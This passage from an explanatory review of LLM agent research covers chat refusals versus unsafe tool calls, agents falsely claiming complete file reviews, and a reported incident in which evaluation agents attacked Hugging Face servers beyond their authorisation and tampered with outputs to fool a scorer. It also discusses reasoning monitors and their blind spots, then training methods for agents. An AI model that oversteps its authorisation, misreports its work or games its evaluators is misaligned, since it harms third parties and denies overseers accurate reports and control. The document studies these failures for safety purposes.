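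The researchers report how often a request that the model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call. To judge whether the chat refusal was informative, one also needs the rate for requests that the model had not refused. It follows from their other results. If $r$ is the share of requests refused in chat, $d$ the unsafe share of those, and $u$ the unsafe share of all requests, then the unsafe share of the rest is

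$$x = \frac{u - r\,d}{1-r}$$

For Qwen3-14B, this gives $(0.544 - 0.753 \times 0.519)/0.247 \approx 0.62$. The results for all five models, in per cent, are:

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call if refused in chat | Unsafe call if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 52 | 62 |
| Mistral-7B | 44 | 29 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 23 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 13 | 24 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 10 | 14 |

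Llama and Gemma are roughly half as likely to make an unsafe call when they refuse in chat, but a refusal hardly changes the risk for Qwen, which refused about as often as Llama. Two models with the same score on a chat test can therefore differ greatly in how safely they act as agents.

Command R's low rates are also misleading. It called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

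The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having tools, because only the tool versions of the requests named particular tools. The models are also fairly small and old. But *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes related evidence from training. MacDiarmid and colleagues found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave more broadly. Ordinary safety training removed the misbehaviour in tests that resembled chat but not in tests where the model acted as an agent.

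### Reports of finished work

People who delegate work to an agent often rely on its final report. Smyth and colleagues tested whether these reports are true by asking 12 models to review sets of files, for example to decide whether a payments service was ready for release. The files fitted within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the researchers prompted each one to explain what its review had covered.

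Software then went through the record of each run. It counted a file as opened if even one line unique to that file had reached the agent. By this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Another model compared the final reports of these incomplete reviews with the record:

| Model | Incomplete reviews (% of runs) | Falsely claimed to be complete (% of incomplete) | Gap not mentioned (% of incomplete) | Gap admitted (% of incomplete) |
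|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 59 | 0 | 41 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 74 | 2 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 58 | 37 | 5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 | 10 | 66 | 24 |
| All 12 models | 68 | 53 | 28 | 20 |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates don't apply to agents' work in general. The study had only five tasks, and the researchers made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward a convincing summary whether or not the agent has done the work, but they didn't test this explanation.

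Reports from ordinary use are consistent with the experiment, but they don't show how often agents misreport their actions, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described, and 10.3% of these involved an agent misreporting what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged after reporting otherwise.

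An agent can make a false report without trying to deceive anyone. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the agents' false claims overstated the task's success. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded to a different branch (a separate line of changes) from the one the requested pull request was tracking. The agent may have believed its report, since its tests had passed.

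"Completed" can also be ambiguous. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), agents falsely reported completion more often after the researchers took away their means of continuing and their responsibility for the task. The paper points out that a model may have meant that it had nothing left to do, rather than that the user's task was finished.

According to *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), some agents in simulated physical settings reported success after making no progress, perhaps because they misjudged the situation or used the report as a way to stop. InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 attempts but never reported it in 201 of them, and mostly kept moving around instead. An agent's report, or the lack of one, is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it succeeded.

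### Acting without permission

An action is out of scope if nobody authorised the agent to take it, whether or not the action is out of distribution (unfamiliar from the training data). The user and the owners of the affected systems decide what is allowed. A database query is routine for most agents, but it is out of scope if the agent has no permission to read the records. Using a tool with an unfamiliar name is in scope if the user supplied the tool for the task.

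This distinction matters because agents can still do considerable harm when they stray from their tasks, even though they lose much of their accuracy in unfamiliar settings, such as when their tools change. Events at OpenAI in July 2026 are an example.

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of security tasks in which an agent must break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code called the flag. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part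 in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The agents were effective at work nobody had asked them to do. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They divided up the work, shared what they discovered and assigned coordinators, also without being asked.

Their choice of target was much less impressive. The agents had already worked out how to produce valid flags, but they believed that a scorer would read their records and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning more about this scorer. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags. They carried out a difficult attack largely because they misunderstood how the test worked, much as Opus 4.7 misread the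 rules of a coloured grid.

Nor does a low success rate offer much protection when many agents try the same thing. If each of 700 agents independently had a 0.5% chance of finding a way in, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1 - (1-0.005)^{700} \approx 97\%$$

The real attempts weren't independent, because the agents shared their methods. That probably helped them, since one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds of others. Several agents crashed their own runs in risky experiments, but the rest carried on.

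Many agents recognised that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the limit but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A few held back, including one that refused to join what it called malicious activity. METR concludes that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, though it checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for whether agents understood that their behaviour was unintended. A search of all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person and none that did.

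It is less clear how far the attack was out of distribution. OpenAI says the message board took the models outside their typical training distribution, in which agents communicate through a tool that the company provides. But it also found in its review that agents had occasionally improvised such channels during training, and that training had reinforced the habit. Unauthorised probing of computer systems had also become more common over part of the main model's training. The agents may have been practising some of these skills for months, which makes the incident weaker evidence of competence in entirely new settings. It is still a strong reason not to rely on agents' clumsiness for safety, because OpenAI hadn't intended to teach these habits and learned of much of this history only afterwards.

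The incident is also weak evidence of how often ordinary products would do this. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In the company's preliminary tests, its production software and system prompt could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold.

### When written reasoning predicts action

The Hugging Face agents' words often matched their actions. An agent that writes "We should continue" and then continues is acting consistently with what it wrote. The agents wrote this reasoning while deciding what to do, so a chat test or a final report would not have captured it.

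Okcu and colleagues' grid game gives some experimental support for treating such reasoning as informative, since borrowed reasoning usually changed the model's move.

In the July incident, the agents' reasoning may have been more reliable than the record of their actions. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls whose output agents had falsified, though only in small tests. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. Yet the agents openly discussed their attempts at tampering in their reasoning, apparently because they were trying to fool an automated scorer and didn't expect it to read that reasoning.

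OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were, but the company made the claim after it knew what to look for. OpenAI also doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have raised. METR didn't investigate how effective the safeguards were, so its findings can't confirm the claim.

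A monitor has to follow an agent's reasoning through to the decision, because awareness of a danger isn't a reliable sign that the agent will act safely. Cartagena and Teixeira used keywords to sort the runs in which models had made forbidden calls. In 222 of Claude's 254 such runs, its reasoning identified the danger before it went ahead. In one, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and resolved to follow proper security practice, but then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if it lacked permission. The controls did stop it in that run.

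Signals inside the model can also help predict an unsafe call. Gupta and colleagues measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing, just before each model responded. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the pattern was weaker in the unsafe run 76–86% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% expected by chance. Restoring the pattern to its level in chat prevented 13–90% of the unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The pattern is therefore more useful for predicting what an agent will do than for making it choose a safer action.

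Written reasoning can also leave out what influenced a decision. Yanda Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which Cartagena and Teixeira cite, found that the rate at which models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20%, though it varied between models and kinds of hint. A plan to do something forbidden in an agent's reasoning is good evidence of what it may do next, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent will stay within its task.

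## Ways to narrow the gap

Reading an agent's reasoning may help a monitor stop a harmful action, but it doesn't make the agent any better at its task. Developers have four main ways to do that, and each one changes a different part of the loop between model and environment:

| Approach | What it changes | What the developer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Translate the environment into words | What the model reads | A program that picks out the facts that matter |
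| Let the model write code | What chooses each single action | An interface that programs can use |
| Add actions to the model's vocabulary | What the model can output | Access to the model's weights, and training |
| Train through interaction | What the model has learned | A simulator that gives rewards |

An agent can improve greatly in the environments it trained in but hardly at all in others, so a score means little without knowing whether the test environment was new to the agent.

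### Translating the environment into words

A model that plays a game badly from the screen may play it better from a written description. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4o from the screen on seven Atari games with rare rewards. The model received four frames, spaced six time steps apart to make movement easier to see, and picked an action from a list. These are its scores in four of the games, beside those of Rainbow, a conventional game-playing network, after 2.5 million steps of training:

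| Game | GPT-4o | Rainbow | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 21 | 32 | 29.6 |
| Gravitar | 500 | 199 | 3,351 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 50 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 20 | 1,188 |

GPT-4o often described its task correctly. In Montezuma's Revenge, it named the key as its goal but mistimed the movements needed to reach it. In Venture, it failed to identify its own character, a small pink square.

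TextAtari, another benchmark from 2025, replaces the screen with detailed descriptions of the same kind of game. According to Sasso and colleagues, language models reason and plan much more effectively over long games when given these descriptions. Their one-sentence summary includes no figures, so it supports the approach but doesn't show how much it helps. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer models may need this help less.

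Translating a game's state into text leaves out details. To time a jump, a player needs a description like "The skull is 14 pixels away and moves 2 pixels per step", which means the skull will arrive in seven steps, rather than just "A skull is rolling towards you". The translator's programmer therefore has to know that distance and speed matter. Detailed descriptions also take up more of the model's context. At 200 tokens per step, a game of 1,000 steps takes 200,000 tokens.

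The translator may also do the hardest part of the task. In Venture, GPT-4o failed to identify the pink square as the player, and a description that labels the square does that step for the model. When nobody knows yet which details matter, it is safest to transcribe everything, as the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses do, but the model then receives thousands of symbols instead of a description.

Describing an environment in text also doesn't remove the need to explore it. Sasso and colleagues put four older language models in a five-by-five grid described entirely by coordinates. The models went almost straight to a reward when they could read its position. When the reward was hidden, they kept returning to squares they had already searched, and instructions to use a record of visited squares only partly helped. In a multi-armed bandit game, models explored more efficiently when the prompt told them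 to find out which arm was best than when it told them to pull the best arm.

### Letting the model write code

A model can also write a program that chooses the actions. This worked well when Claude solved the sliding puzzle and when GPT-6 Astra computed routes through a maze. In both cases the model could write down the rules, and the rest was a long calculation that a computer could do reliably.

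A program that an agent writes still depends on the agent's assumptions about the environment. In AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, agents act by writing short Python programs that call the apps' functions. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini. In 36.7% of them, the agent acted without looking up a fact it needed. In 33.3%, the agent's action contradicted a fact already in its record. These shares are rough because the sample is small and another model classified the failures.

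Some agents found a relevant note and wrote a program to process it without reading it, guessing its format. In another case, a user wanted a payment card removed from every app, but the agent deleted it from one and never checked the others. Code like this can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. A program can also carry out 50 wrong actions before the model receives the result of the first.

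Jiang and colleagues' remedy, ACCORD, adds a second agent that pauses every action that would change something, such as placing an order. It searches the record for conflicting facts and can look up missing ones with read-only calls. It then approves the action or sends the conflicting evidence back to the first agent. This raised GPT-5-mini's success on AppWorld's harder tasks from 42.0% to 62.6% without further training, but it requires extra model calls before each change. Having the model refine its own proposed actions lowered its success on the ordinary tasks from 63.7% to 60.1%, so new information seems to help more than having the model reconsider.

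All the agents in AppWorld act through code, so these results don't show how they would do without it. In ALFWorld, where actions are short English commands, the same two causes accounted for 28 of 30 sampled failures. The tasks are different, but the comparison suggests that agents act on missing or overlooked facts with or without code. Code solves the problem of applying known rules many times, but if the agent doesn't know a fact, the error appears in the program instead of the action.

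### Adding actions that are not words

A model normally writes its calculator requests as text for a parser to extract. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces EARL, a method that removes the parser by giving the model extra outputs that are themselves actions.

The model starts in a language mode, where it can write ordinary text or choose a routing action that opens an environment such as the calculator. Once inside, it can choose only that environment's own actions, which for a calculator are the digits and signs on its buttons. Pressing the equals button returns the result as text and puts the model back in language mode. If $f(h)$ is the model's internal summary of the history $h$, $w_a$ the weights for action $a$ and $\mathcal{A}_e$ the set of actions available in environment $e$, then

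$$\pi(a \mid h, e) = \frac{\exp\big(w_a \cdot f(h)\big)}{\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}_e} \exp\big(w_b \cdot f(h)\big)}$$

Anything outside the set has a probability of zero, so the model can't start a sentence halfway through a calculation.

Yue and colleagues copied the starting weights for the new outputs from the words that describe the actions. At first, the model is therefore about as likely to open the calculator as to write "calculate". The tokens that RT-2 reassigned to robot movements did not start with weights from related words, and a button whose effect nobody can name would have no word to copy from.

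A model that has never used a calculator may still seldom open it, which is why EARL includes counterfactual training. Suppose that the model makes four attempts at a problem and they all score 0. For each attempt, the software picks a point where the model gave the word "calculate" a fairly high probability. It forces the model to open the calculator there and lets it continue. If $r_i$ is the original score and $r_i'$ the score of the forced attempt, training changes the probabilities of the choices in the forced attempt in proportion to

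$$A_i = r_i' - r_i$$

A forced attempt that scores 1 has an advantage of 1, so its choices become more likely. If at least one ordinary attempt succeeds, training uses the ordinary attempts instead, with

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of their scores. With two successes in four, both are 0.5, so each success gets +1 and each failure −1. As in retraining on the model's own actions, the model learns from real results, but here they include the results of an action it would rarely have tried.

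One test was Countdown, in which the model has to combine four numbers to reach a target. Yue and colleagues varied the two parts of EARL separately, with these success rates in per cent:

| | Ordinary RL | Counterfactual training |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator requests written as text | 58.2 | 67.2 |
| Added actions | 75.1 | 80.1 |

Both parts helped, and the added actions helped more. They also almost eliminated the error of entering a number that wasn't in the problem. The model made this error about 0.74 times per attempt when it had counterfactual training but still made requests in text, compared with 0.001 times under EARL.

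Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on four kinds of number problem together. With EARL, it solved 84.3% of new Countdown problems, a kind it had trained on, compared with 66.7% for the best alternative. This large gain did not carry over to harder, less familiar arithmetic problems, which had up to seven numbers instead of five and were much more often written partly in words. EARL scored 78.1% on these, slightly below the 80.3% for ordinary RL with text requests. A 3-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

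In another task, the model had to sort hidden numbers by asking which of two was larger and swapping pairs. It learned to sort four numbers perfectly, using 5.71 comparisons and 1.917 swaps on average. The number of swaps is the lowest possible average:

$$4 - \left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4}\right) \approx 1.917$$

The lowest possible average is 4.67 comparisons per list, so the method still used about one more than necessary. Its training included lists of four, and it was not yet perfect on lists of five.

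EARL takes more work to set up than a parser. A developer has to define each environment's actions, change the software that generates text, and train the model, which rules out most commercial models. Yue and colleagues tested it on calculations and sorting, where each action has an exact effect, and left robots to future work.

### Letting small networks explore first

EARL makes the language model explore, while SCOUT gives most of the exploration to much smaller networks. *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested SCOUT on six games: Sokoban, FrozenLake, a four-by-four Sudoku, a two-by-two Rubik's Cube, the number game 2048 and a choice between two slot-machine arms.

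Training starts with small networks called scouts. A scout has about 10,000 parameters, runs on an ordinary processor and sees the game's state as numbers, without any written rules. Wang and colleagues trained scouts with two standard RL methods. One of these, DQN, estimates the value $Q$ of each action in each state. When an action earns reward $r$ and leads to state $s'$, training moves the estimate towards

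$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Suppose a Sokoban move gives a reward of $-0.1$, the best next move has an estimated value of 0.9, and $\gamma$, which discounts later rewards, is 0.99. The target is then $-0.1 + 0.99 \times 0.9 \approx 0.79$. A scout that had valued the move at 0.5 would raise its estimate. Learning accurate values takes many games, but each game takes almost no compute.

The better scout for each task then plays 4,000 games, and software turns them into dialogue. Each user message contains the rules and a board, and the model's reply is the scout's move. Scouts don't reason in words, so the part of the reply reserved for reasoning stays empty. The language model learns to imitate these replies.

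Finally, the language model trains with RL by playing the games itself, and from this point it has to write some reasoning before each move. In simple games it often just writes the move twice, but in Sudoku it learned to write a short analysis of the missing numbers.

These are the success rates for Qwen2.5-3B, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the DQN scout and an untrained Gemini 2.5 Pro for comparison:

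| Test | Untrained | RL alone | Imitation | Imitation, then RL | Scout | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, slippery | 0.33 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Sokoban, one box | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Sudoku | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Cube, scrambled by three turns | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
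| Average of all ten tests | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.60 |

SCOUT more than doubled the average score of RL alone. The comparison with Gemini is less impressive than it looks, because the small model had trained on each game and Gemini hadn't. The three cube tests account for about four-fifths of the difference between the two models' scores, and they scored the same on Sudoku and one-box Sokoban.

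The language model can also outperform the scouts it imitates. Wang and colleagues stopped training one set of scouts a tenth of the way through, when they solved 34% of the three-turn cubes and 55% of the Sudokus. A language model that imitated these scouts and then trained by RL reached 60% and 98%. SCOUT also helped a model that received Sokoban as images, which scored 0.95 with SCOUT and 0.57 with RL alone.

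On the three-turn cube, SCOUT used 9.6 hours of GPU time, compared with 24 for RL alone, for the same number of RL steps. Training the scout took about ten minutes on a CPU. But the method requires a simulator that provides the full state as numbers or images, a small set of actions and a reward. A developer who has all this can train a scout that scores 0.83 and costs far less to run than a language model, so putting the skill into a language model is worthwhile mainly if the model can combine it with other abilities or apply it to new tasks.

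### What carries over to new environments

SCOUT's evidence of transfer comes from harder versions of a game the model was trained on. A model trained on Rubik's Cubes scrambled by three turns solved 58% of cubes scrambled by four turns and 45% of those scrambled by five. One table's caption describes a test of transfer from FrozenLake to Sokoban, but the table doesn't include the result.

In March 2026, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, tested transfer between environments directly. They trained models by RL in one of five text environments and tested them in all five. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, these were SearchQA (answering questions with a search engine), TextCraft (making items as in Minecraft) and BabyAI (moving around a grid). The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters:

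| Trained in | 3B, same environment | 3B, other four | 7B, same environment | 7B, other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +72.6 | +6.3 | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA | +18.1 | +4.7 | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft | +59.4 | −0.7 | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld | +78.6 | +4.9 | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI | +24.7 | +1.4 | +21.8 | −3.2 |
| Average | +50.7 | +3.3 | +41.5 | +3.4 |

Gains in new environments were less than a tenth of those in the training environment. Scores rose in only 28 of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment. The largest rise was 18.5 points on WebShop, for the 7B model trained on SearchQA. Both tasks involve searching, and the trained agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting the whole instruction into the search box.

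After training on BabyAI, the 7B model's score on WebShop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. Xi and colleagues explain that BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, so the agent came to depend on the list. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 3B model's WebShop score rose by 13 points after the same training.

Training in several environments one after another worked better. The 7B model trained on WebShop and then on TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, while its WebShop score only fell from 86.5 to 86.3. Wang and colleagues trained one model on five of their games in sequence, and it reached an average of 0.91 without getting worse at the earlier ones. Developers can therefore keep adding environments to an agent's training, but these gains are still in environments the agent was trained on.

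New scenes within a trained environment are an easier test. In October 2026, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld's household tasks with a small penalty for repetition. The agent loses a fixed amount $\gamma$ whenever the new observation $o_{t+1}$ is already in $s_t$, the set of observations it has seen in that attempt:

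$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}[\,o_{t+1} \in s_t\,]$$

Every failed command in ALFWorld gets the same reply, so the first failure is free and every later one costs something. Dupty and colleagues set the penalty at one-fortieth of the reward for success. They compared their agent with one that they trained by GiGPO, another RL method, without the penalty. The success rates, in per cent, were:

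| Agent | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 89.1 | 82.8 |
| RL with the repetition penalty | 95.3 | 94.5 |

The penalised agent did almost as well in new homes as in familiar ones. Each figure comes from 128 attempts by one trained model, so another training run could give a different gap. The new homes also had the same commands and kinds of task as the familiar ones, so the result doesn't show transfer to a new environment.

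The two agents used different RL methods, but Dupty and colleagues also ran a shorter comparison in which only the penalty differed. In new scenes, the penalty reduced the share of repeated observations from 61.8% to 36.6% and raised the share of attempts in which the agent found the object it needed from 64.8% to 85.9%.

### Unfamiliar text or expensive exploration

Researchers disagree about why RL alone teaches language models so little in games like Sokoban. Chen and colleagues, who developed SPA, blame the mismatch between the games and the model's pretraining data. Wang and colleagues say the main obstacle is how much computation exploration takes. A language model has to run billions of parameters for every token, and it chooses from over 30,000 tokens when the game has only a handful of moves. The vocabulary size somewhat overstates the problem, since most of those tokens have almost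 no probability of being chosen.

The two accounts are compatible. If one attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected cost of finding the first success is

$$\frac{c}{p}$$

Suppose one sequence of three turns solves a cube, and an agent picks each turn at random from six options. It will succeed on average once in $6^3 = 216$ attempts. A scout can easily make that many attempts, but a language model needs a lot of compute to do so. Using a scout reduces the compute per attempt, $c$. SPA tries to increase the chance of success per attempt, $p$, which is higher for a model that can read the board and predict what its moves will do. Unfamiliar text can therefore be one reason exploration takes so much compute.

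SCOUT's success doesn't show which factor matters more. The scouts' games give the language model both examples of good moves and practice at connecting thousands of unfamiliar boards with moves, and it could have benefited from either. Wang and colleagues also attribute much of the saving in processor time to shorter replies, so the saving doesn't come from exploration alone.

In Wang and colleagues' results, perplexity also poorly predicts how much a model can learn through RL. The 3B model trained by RL alone scored 0.87 on FrozenLake without slipping, which has the highest perplexity of the games measured, but only 0.06 on Sudoku, which has the lowest. A 7B model trained the same way scored 0.74 on Sudoku, although its perplexity may also differ from the 3B model's.

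The clearest evidence that both causes matter comes from Wang and colleagues' own tests of SPA on the 1.5B model. These are success rates on the same scale as before:

| Test | RL alone | SPA | SCOUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, slippery | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Sokoban, one box | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Sokoban, two boxes | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Sudoku | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Cube, scrambled by three turns | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.84 |

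Learning how the board changes helped a great deal on three of these tests, as the mismatch account predicts. It hardly helped with two boxes or the cube, where the agent may still seldom find a solution to learn from. The scouts' games helped much more there. However, Wang and colleagues were testing a rival method, and SPA's results varied between models.

Dupty and colleagues' penalty for repetition gives the agent no expert games to imitate, so its results are separate evidence about exploration. The penalty helped the agent in ALFWorld, which both sides of the dispute count as familiar. Poor exploration can therefore hold back a language model even when it has no trouble with the text.
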